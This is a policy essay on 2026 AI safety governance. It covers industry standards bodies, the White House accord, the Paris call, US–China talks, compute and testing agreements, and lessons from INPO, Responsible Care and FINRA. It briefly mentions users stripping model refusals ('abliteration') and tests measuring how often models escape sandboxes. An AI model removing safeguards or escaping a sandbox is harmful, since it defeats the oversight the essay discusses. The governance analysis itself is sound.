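The Frontier Model Forum is the only standing body of frontier developers in operation. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

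This agreement lets a company warn its rivals about a new attack without also telling attackers. The forum publishes reports on good safety practice but seems to publish no count of these warnings. Outsiders cannot tell how much members share, or whether a warning has ever led a company to change a model.

According to 李, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent auditors. Accreditation could help settle disputes like the one over Anthropic's choice of Accenture if the rules limited an auditor's other business with the companies it examines. None of the reported functions involves counting compute.

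The plan grew out of Demis Hassabis's July proposal for either a public–private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that his model was FINRA, which oversees US brokers. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that industry should provide most of the money because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough compute for large-scale tests.

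The US government already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some of the Authority's planners doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. The planners have not settled how CAISI and the Authority would divide the work. There is a good case for industry funding, but the companies being tested would then pay the testers' salaries, which would create a conflict of interest.

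Self-regulation was the three companies' second choice. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

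Without federal powers, the Authority could not force a company to submit to a test. Its planners want it to decide which models need evaluation, but they have not said how it would enforce its decisions. They do not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although the standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Three companies would then decide when a competitor's model is dangerous enough to test.

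The Authority had probably not launched by early December 2026. The Information reported in September that its founders hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. A news aggregator has since reported that it was formally founded, but none of the three companies appears to have announced this.

The planners had a list of possible leaders that included people who had worked for Presidents Trump and Biden, but had not yet approached everyone on it. One candidate for scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR. She knows the work well, but METR assesses OpenAI's models, so she would have to stay out of any decision about accrediting METR.

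Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them, who participates and whose interests they protect. Cohere signed the Paris call two months later, so Gomez evidently accepts common rules when his company has a part in them. The founders could answer much of his criticism by publishing admission rules that smaller companies can meet.

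Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a more awkward criticism, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new body. Three of that forum's four founders are now planning the Authority. To show that it is more than a second discussion group, the Authority would have to do things the forum does not, such as publishing a result that a founder dislikes or refusing to accredit an auditor.

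Zuckerberg objects to industry-wide coordination itself. He wants each company to take responsibility for the safety of its own products, with no private or public body governing AI. Huang likewise calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. One argument for this view is that a company has more reason to test carefully when it has no shared certificate to rely on. Companies that test in different ways are also less likely to miss the same fault.

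But the Hugging Face breach harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Making each developer responsible for its own safety also gives a cautious developer no way to find out whether its rivals are cautious. Zuckerberg's view is easier to defend for testing than for compute, since Meta can test its own models but cannot audit Google's data centres.

### Companies convened by the White House

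On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then does its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

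The accord starts from Zuckerberg's position, stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step. But the signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so he has accepted a modest form of the coordination he had rejected.

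The companies in the accord do not share an auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six companies could hire six auditors who each apply different tests, and nobody could then tell whether a clean report means the same thing for each company. The regular meetings are the natural place to fix this.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

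On this timetable, companies hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due, which could be useful if the auditors comment on the drafts. But the board review is due on the same day as the standards, so it can establish that controls exist but can hardly show whether they work. All of these dates are for each company's internal work, and the statement included no date for standards that the companies would share.

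The participants also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries that bear on cryptography, a matter that concerned all the companies. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Regular meetings with officials can handle such questions quickly, even without their own staff or procedures.

Some people would rather have a workable national accord now than wait for an international one, and the timing so far supports them. The White House and the companies went from signing the accord to setting tasks with dates in 65 days. All six companies are American, so one government can bring them together and later turn their promises into law, which the accord mentions as a possibility. Other countries could then copy what works. OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a global push for standards on AI systems that improve themselves,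 which treats national leadership as a route to international rules.

This approach is vulnerable because it depends on one administration. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in mid-September and signed the accord two weeks later. He could change his mind again just as quickly, and the companies have no secretariat to keep the meetings going without him.

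### The Paris call

The Paris call of 9 November 2026 came out of a partly virtual meeting of about 50 political leaders, company heads, researchers and others. Accounts differ on which governments signed it. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian government's list, given in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

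All three countries took part in the meeting. They may have signed soon afterwards, or the Dutch list may mistakenly include participants that had not signed. News reports in early December still counted six governments, so six is the safer number.

The companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's list also includes Sakana AI. Four civil society groups also signed, according to Sabah.

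The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This would be an improvement, because developers' current reports are hard to compare. The companies also promised mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and the governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The text covers misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control in some detail but does not mention compute.

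Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them to judge what is appropriate. They also promise to comply with safety standards that the competent national authorities establish or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important national authority is the US government, which did not sign the call. The governments that signed could still set conditions for models sold in their own countries, but so far they have not used the call to do so.

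The US government did not sign, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. BetaKit notes that the Chinese government, Google and Meta are also missing. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that the French presidency's list of participants included no official EU representative. An evaluation framework that bypasses the EU might conflict with its AI Act, which already binds three of the signatories.

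Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the call would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary promises had not worked before. He did not object to the call's content. His criticism applies to the promises about disclosure and shutdown, which are burdensome to keep and which nobody checks. It matters less for the repository, since anyone will be able to see whether it exists and who has contributed.

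Canada's experience also shows why countries without a leading developer want to join such a forum. At the end of November, the Canadian government disclosed that intruders, apparently helped by AI tools, had broken into its networks and stolen information. The affected departments included defence and foreign affairs. Prime Minister Mark Carney then called for international coordination, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026). He acknowledged that the US administration takes a different position, but noted that OpenAI and Anthropic support such efforts.

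The United Kingdom wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026. A coalition can start sooner than a body that waits for every large country to agree, but it might end up with much the same members as the Paris call.

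Comparing the lists shows how little the arrangements overlap:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (planned) | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
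| Cohere, Mistral AI | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese developers | No | No | No | No |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in all four columns. If each arrangement writes its own standards, those two companies will have to satisfy four sets, while Amazon and xAI will each face one. A company could also choose the arrangement with the least demanding standards. The Paris signatories offer a partial remedy by proposing to build on existing frameworks, including the work of the government institutes' International Network.

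### The US–China dialogue

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. China calls the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue, and the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

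The channel was still a plan in mid-November. Trump and Xi were due to take it further at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On 2 December, Carney said the next six months would show whether the main AI powers could agree on safety measures, which suggests that the summit had not settled much.

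A hotline would be useful in an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether the agreement will define an "incident" and who will staff each end of the hotline.

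Wu's second question connects the hotline to the national arrangements. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, the US official on the line could say little until the company explained what had happened. The official would need a quick, reliable report from the company, which the Standards Authority's planned incident rules could provide for. China would need something similar for its own developers.

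Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Exchanging test methods is a more modest and sensible first step, because neither side has to reveal its models or trust the other's results. A compute limit would require both, along with inspection methods that are not yet ready.

### What missing members do to a testing agreement

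Most of these arrangements do not include Chinese developers, smaller companies or companies that publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their absence weakens an agreement on compute monitoring more than one on safety testing.

A test of Google's model is informative whether or not Meta has joined. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance per year of an accident like the Hugging Face breach, and shared testing halves it. If all ten join, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.5 to 0.25 a year. If only seven join, it falls to

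7 × 0.025 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.325,

which is 70 per cent of the full benefit. An agreement on testing can therefore start with whoever is willing and grow later.

Deliberate misuse is different because criminals can choose which model to use, so a single untested model can undo most of the members' work. If seven developers fix their models to refuse to help with an attack, a criminal can turn to one of the other three. The fixes still help if the seven have the most capable models, but only until the others catch up.

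A forum can download an open-weight model and examine its internals without the developer's permission, which is more access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, so the forum could test those models without any agreement with China. However, it could start only after a model's release, and it would learn nothing about how the developer had used the model internally before then.

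A warning issued after a model's weights are published helps people defend themselves, but the developer can no longer recall the copies. Users can also remove a model's refusals, a practice called abliteration, which the Paris signatories acknowledged as a risk. Tests of an open-weight model should therefore measure what it can do once someone has removed its safeguards. A developer that joined the forum could have its model tested this way before publication, when a bad result could still change its decision. Open-weight developers are therefore worth recruiting, even though their models are easy to test without them.

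Smaller developers are absent partly because meetings and tests cost money. If algorithms keep improving, a small company will eventually be able to build a model as dangerous as today's largest, and a forum that has never dealt with such companies may not notice. Their absence could also make the tests worse, because engineers at three large companies will naturally write tests and reporting rules that suit large companies, and a developer with 20 employees may be unable to comply. Charging fees in proportion to revenue and sharing test software would make it easier for small developers to join.

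Testing also puts members at only a small disadvantage to rivals who stay out. Under Hassabis's proposal, a company would wait up to 30 days before releasing a model. An outsider would gain up to a month at each release, but the member could keep developing its next model during the wait. If members adopted the joint pause that Alaga and Schuett describe, outsiders would gain for as long as the pause lasted, and the testing agreement would start to have the same problem as a limit on compute.

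### What missing members do to a compute agreement

A compute limit puts its members at a greater disadvantage the longer an outsider ignores it. In Dean and Larsen's example, members of an agreement have 80 per cent of the world's capabilities compute and cut it by 70 per cent. Of every 100 units, the members keep 24 and the outsiders still have 20. The world total falls by 56 per cent, which is a large slowdown, but the outsiders' share rises from 20 to 45 per cent.

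The outsiders may then take the lead. If an outsider is six months behind and members slow to half their former speed, the gap closes in

6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months.

After that, nobody is monitoring the most advanced developer. Members who foresee this will be reluctant to sign. Under the scores in the opening section, a developer that knows its rival will race does better by racing too. Even a perfect auditor inside the forum cannot change that if the rival is outside it.

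The calculation assumes that the outsider's progress doesn't depend on the members. If half of it comes from copying members' models and published ideas, and that half slows along with them, the outsider's speed falls to 75 per cent. The gap then takes 24 months to close (6 ÷ 0.25). Governments can also slow an outsider by restricting its supply of chips, as the United States does with China. But such restrictions can divide the members. The National reports that a new measure against China, which Amodei has pushed for, is meeting opposition in the Netherlands. The country is home to ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, and the Dutch government signed the Paris call.

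These figures apply mainly to China, because no other country outside the White House Accord has developers and data centres on a similar scale. A forum of companies cannot solve the problem alone, since OpenAI cannot inspect a Chinese data centre or persuade Beijing to open one. A compute limit that includes Chinese developers needs both the US and Chinese governments. A limit that excludes them could be shorter or milder, so that members keep most of their lead. If members slowed to 80 per cent of their former speed, for instance, an independent rival would take 30 months to close a six-month gap.

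A developer outside the agreement also weakens it by publishing its model's weights. Training a model from scratch might take 3 × 10^25 operations, while improving a published one might take another 3 × 10^24. A company that starts from the published model therefore uses a tenth of the compute and may stay under a limit on individual training runs. The forum could count the original model's training compute toward the company's total, but the original developer may never have disclosed it.

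It matters less whether small developers join. A company with 1 per cent of the world's capabilities compute can add little to the total, and auditing it would take time that auditors could better spend on a large member. But members that cut their own research will have spare chips, which they could rent to a small outsider that does the same research. An agreement should therefore count all capabilities research on a member's chips towards the limit, including research by companies that rent them.

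An agreement to monitor compute needs members that a testing agreement could do without. Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord, knows who buys its chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, rent data-centre capacity to other AI developers and have records that could show whether a developer has left something out of its reports. The planned Standards Authority includes Google, which both uses chips and rents them out, but not Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon. If its founders decided to monitor compute, they would need to admit these suppliers or sign contracts for their records.

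## Rules that keep such bodies working, and what makes them fail

A forum can recruit every important developer and still achieve little if its members ignore the rules, take control of the staff or stop funding it. Three older industry bodies dealt with these dangers in different ways.

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. Ten years later the US chemical industry started Responsible Care, a code of good practice that its companies applied to themselves. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Demis Hassabis took as his model for an AI standards body, writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Industry funds all three. They differ mainly in what happens to a member that performs badly.

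### A code without enforcement

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association therefore required its members, from October 1989, to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

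The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

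*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which US factories must report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities.

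Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. The weight was one divided by the number of pounds at which an accidental spill requires emergency action. One pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with similar ones:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size and sector in that year.

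Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not. They also polluted more than other companies in the same sectors. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they advised caution about claiming that the programme had slowed members' improvement. They were more confident that it had not sped it up.

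They attribute the result to two problems that economists expect in any club without penalties. Poor performers join because membership makes them look respectable (adverse selection), and members then skip the effort because nobody checks (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) adds free riding, since the whole industry shares a reputation that only some companies pay to improve. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), an Australian study, had already found collective action problems in Responsible Care.

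The American study has limits. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990 while members continued at their old rate. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that stayed out. If so, comparing members with non-members understates its benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation, and emissions data do not cover worker accidents.

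The industry later replaced the programme's codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, calls adding mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. Their results are therefore evidence about self-grading without penalties, not about Responsible Care in its present form.

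### An insurer, a regulator and a law

INPO sends a team to each US nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who know where a plant is likely to cut corners. It grades the plant on a five-point scale and shares the grade with the company but does not publish it. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a yearly meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

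Operators also have financial reasons to care about the grade. The mutual insurer that covers US plants considers it when setting premiums. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than*, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He strongly favors INPO and scorns the government regulator, but the link between INPO and insurance is well established. Under the federal Price–Anderson Act, the owners of all US reactors must also contribute if an accident at one of them causes more damage than its own insurance covers.

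AI developers could copy this arrangement. Suppose six of them agreed to split the cost of any accident equally. A $600 million accident would cost each of them $100 million, so the other five would want good inspectors at the company most likely to cause one. But the company responsible would pay $500 million less than it would alone, which gives it less reason to be careful. Shared liability works only if the inspections are good enough to make up for that.

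INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Joseph Rees, whose research on INPO they cite, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

A regulator with access to such inspections may be tempted to do fewer of its own. In 1990 two members of Congress asked for a review of the NRC's relationship with INPO. GAO (1991), the report from Congress's audit office, quotes their view that INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's work if the NRC used them properly. The NRC and INPO still cooperate closely, and together they prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

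Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but the evidence for this is limited. Every US operator joined, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members. The NRC was also tightening its rules during INPO's early years, so although INPO may deserve much of the credit, its effect is hard to separate from the NRC's.

US law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker cannot avoid its rules by staying out. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rule changes and hears appeals against its penalties.

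A body with so much power needs a government willing to grant that power and supervise its use. In November 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start without a law granting it such power, so at first it would resemble early Responsible Care more than FINRA.

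### Why organisations die or stop working

Research on international organisations covers many more bodies, although their members are governments. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 organisations created between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a similar dataset in which 200 of 534 organisations have ended.

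| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It was inactive for more than ten years | 48 |
| It merged with another or became part of it | 40 |
| Its treaty expired | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

An organisation's work can continue after the organisation ends. In 101 cases, nearly half the total, another organisation replaced or absorbed the one that ended. Technical bodies were especially likely to end this way. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that their members still wanted the service but could not reform the organisation that provided it.

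Many organisations ceased to exist during wars and depressions. Of the 47 that existed at the start of the First World War, 16 closed during the war or in the decade after it. The survivors had an average of 14 members in 1914, and the others had seven. Only two of the 19 technical organisations closed, while both security organisations did.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, concludes that external shocks are among the leading immediate reasons international organisations end, and that organisations are most vulnerable when they are new, small or without a central staff. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 per cent of organisations less than ten years old ended, about twice the rate for all organisations. A large membership lowers the risk because a body with 150 members can survive a quarrel between two of them.

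The statistics cannot prove that adding members would help an organisation survive. In the 2018 model, an organisation with ten more members has about a 27 per cent lower risk of death at any given age (1 − e^(−0.032 × 10)). But the model counts members at the end of an organisation's life, or in 2015 if it survived. Some of the association therefore probably arises because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni acknowledges. She did not code voting rules or budgets, because comparisons across two centuries would have been too imprecise. A forum's founders therefore cannot use her data to decide how to set up either.

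An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations that existed at some time between 1948 and 2013 and aimed at free trade among their members. She estimated how much the members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as expected. It was a "zombie" if it met but its members traded less than expected, and dead if it was inactive. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

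Gray found that living organisations tended to have staff who could act independently of member governments and headquarters in places where skilled people wanted to live. She measured a city's attractiveness by the hardship pay the US State Department gives employees posted there. Caricom, the Caribbean trade organisation, set up its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous, but had trouble filling senior posts as crime and poverty increased.

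Governments may also give little independence and a poor location to organisations they never cared about. Gray doubts this, because governments would be unlikely to rent offices and hire staff for a body they expected to fail. She also controlled for how similarly members voted at the United Nations. These arguments are good but not conclusive, since members' trade can fall short for reasons no secretariat controls. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, is also an exception in her data. It counts as alive even though its headquarters are in Jakarta, a hardship post, and its institutions have almost no independent power.

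Gray (2026) distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, and warns that stagnation need not mean failure. An organisation that only holds meetings may preserve its legal authority and records until members want to cooperate again. The government institutes' testing network, which has published no joint exercise since July 2025, could be doing this or could be turning into a zombie. An AI forum could show which is happening by publishing how many tests and audits it planned and finished each year.

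### Entry conditions

The history of Responsible Care suggests that a forum with easy entry will attract companies that want its good name. The forum could require an outside audit before admission and another a year later, but strict conditions shut out companies that most need help. King and Lenox note that laggards have the most to learn from better-run companies, and a careless developer outside the forum can still cause an accident.

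Provisional membership would give companies that only want to advertise their membership little reason to apply, while letting those willing to improve get help. A new member could use the forum's tests and advice but could not advertise its membership until it passed an audit. If it failed twice, it would have to leave.

A company may also see no reason to join. Nash points out that firms can enjoy many benefits of a trade association, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. Trade associations have imposed codes of conduct mostly in industries that the public regards as unsafe or unable to control themselves. The Hugging Face breach gave AI developers that kind of reason to join, but it may weaken if several years pass without another serious accident. A benefit that only members receive, such as cheaper insurance, would be a more lasting reason.

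### Funding and staff

A forum that depends on one or two large members for money can hardly publish a finding against them. Suppose it has a budget of $50 million and its largest member pays 40 per cent. That company could force the forum to cut $20 million within a year by refusing to pay. If no member could pay more than 20 per cent and all paid three years in advance, the loss would be at most $10 million and the staff would have time to replace it. Smaller members would then have to pay higher fees, or the forum would have to accept a smaller budget.

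Gray's findings suggest that a forum should spend first on good staff. Good engineers are expensive in AI, because the forum would compete for them with the companies it examines. It could borrow engineers from its members, as INPO borrows staff from other plants. Borrowed engineers would know current methods, but they would have to return to their employers and might avoid offending a company where they hope to work next. The forum could keep permanent staff in charge of each examination and bar borrowed engineers from examining their own employer. It should also bar them from examining their employer's closest rival, because they would have a reason to judge it too harshly.

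Several overlapping bodies would make recruitment harder. Gray expected organisations with similar aims in the same region to compete for staff and weaken one another, although her statistical tests found no clear effect. Perhaps only a few hundred people can audit a large training run, so the bodies now planning to write AI standards might do better to share a technical staff than to build their own.

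### Voting and capture by members

Members can capture a forum by turning it to their own benefit at the expense of its purpose. They may choose a weak director, approve only tests they expect to pass, or write rules that mainly burden small competitors. This can happen without bribery, because executives who meet every month and face the same problems may sincerely come to think a strict rule is unreasonable.

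The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that an industry-run body can still have power over its members. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry oversees INPO but has given it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on members. Those members, 27 at the time of the report, had a common interest in strict inspections because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers only partly share that interest, since a company might gain customers when a rival has an accident.

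The voting rule determines how easily members can block a decision. Suppose a forum has six members, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a useful change. If the vote must be unanimous, the change passes only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8^6). If four votes are enough, it passes about 90 per cent of the time, but four members could then adopt a reporting rule that suits their data centres and is very burdensome for the other two.

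A forum could require nearly all members to agree before it changes its basic purpose, but only a majority to update a test. Members should not vote on whether one of them has broken a rule, because a rival gains from a guilty finding and an ally may vote to acquit in the hope of the same treatment later. Independent people could decide those cases instead. FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry ones for a similar reason. However, independent people usually know less about the technology and may depend on the companies to explain it.

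### Secrets and publication

Companies tell inspectors more when they trust them to keep secrets. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so a plant manager can admit a problem without it being reported in the press. A forum that leaks even one unreleased model's design may never get the same access again. Forums can reduce this risk by keeping sensitive records on the developer's premises and giving each employee access to only one company's files at a time. These precautions slow the work and make it harder to notice a pattern across several companies.

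Secrecy can also hide the forum's own failures. King and Lenox warn that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen", because companies that would otherwise look different all claim to follow it. They could test Responsible Care only because US law required factories to publish their emissions. Without those data, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on the companies' self-assessments.

No law requires AI developers to publish data as easy to compare across companies as the emissions inventory. A forum could publish each member's results on a few standard measures and keep the details private. For testing, it could publish the share of attempts in which a model escaped its sandbox, but not the method the model used. For compute, it could publish the share used for capabilities research and the share left unexplained, but not the times of individual training runs.

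Publishing each company's results by name puts pressure on those that do poorly, but it also gives every company a reason to dispute its figures. INPO avoids this by keeping its grades private and relying on embarrassment among chief executives and on the insurer's premiums. This can work as long as INPO can turn to a regulator when these pressures fail. A forum without a regulator to turn to needs to publish more, because public criticism may be the only serious penalty it can impose.

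### Penalties

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, and propose that informed outsiders administer them. In the Tuck School article, King says that effective programmes discipline members through either the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups, and often have third parties check compliance. These conclusions fit INPO and FINRA, though they come from a few programmes.

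A penalty deters a company only if its expected cost exceeds the gain from cheating. If a secret training run is worth $500 million and the forum has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, the penalty has to cost the company more than

$500 million ÷ 0.5 = $1 billion.

Few voluntary forums could impose that. If membership is worth $100 million to a company, the threat of expulsion has an expected cost of only $50 million. Better detection helps, but even a forum that caught every breach would need a penalty above $500 million. Most of that penalty would have to come from others, such as insurers who cancel a policy, customers who end contracts or a regulator who stops a release.

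Heavy penalties can make members less honest. A company that expects a ruinous fine for an accidental breach will conceal the breach and contest every finding. The forum should therefore punish concealment more severely than the breach, and treat a prompt confession leniently. After the private clarification stage, it could require a correction within a fixed time, then inform the company's board, then publish the finding and inform a regulator. Expulsion should come last, because the forum cannot inspect a company it has expelled.

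Members may also hesitate to punish one another because each expects to need leniency some day. Automatic consequences would help. For example, the forum could publish any serious finding that a company has not corrected after 60 days, unless the independent panel votes to wait. But a fixed timetable may be unfair to a company that has a good reason for needing longer.

### Revising the rules

Rules about AI go out of date quickly. A test that every model passes is no longer informative, and a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. King lists a place to discuss and negotiate new rules as one feature of the more effective programmes. Many technical organisations have given way to successors, which suggests that members replace a body that cannot make the changes they want.

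Frequent revision gives members more chances to weaken the rules, and a developer planning a year ahead may not know which limit will apply. FINRA's system of public comment and SEC approval guards against self-serving changes, but it can take months. An AI forum could let its technical staff tighten a test or threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 90 days unless the members or the independent panel confirmed it. Loosening a rule would always need a vote and a published reason.

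### Leaving the forum

A member that can leave at any moment can escape every other rule, for example by resigning just before it fails an audit. A notice period guards against this if the member's duties continue until the period ends. The notice should last longer than a large training run, so that a company can't resign and finish a secret run before anyone can react. If runs take about three months, six months' notice would leave some margin. The duty to keep other members' secrets should never expire.

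Long notice periods for leaving make companies more reluctant to join. A forum could offer a trial year during which members may leave with a month's notice, though it would then have to give them less access to shared secrets.

A forum can survive the loss of one member. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one in six withdrawals of states from international organisations precedes the organisation's death. They argue that the remaining members can usually adapt to a single departure, but that several are more dangerous because they take away money and leadership. Some members may have left because the organisation was already failing, in which case the figure overstates how often withdrawal causes the death. A forum with three members is also much more fragile than most organisations in such data, because one resignation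 leaves only an ordinary agreement between two companies.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on speed. Nuclear plants run for decades with much the same equipment, so INPO can visit every two years and find little changed. A developer that releases two models a year would release four between such visits. It might also change how it trains them, which would make the earlier inspection a poor guide. Frequent short checks or continuing access for evaluators would suit AI better, but they would cost more and expose more secrets.

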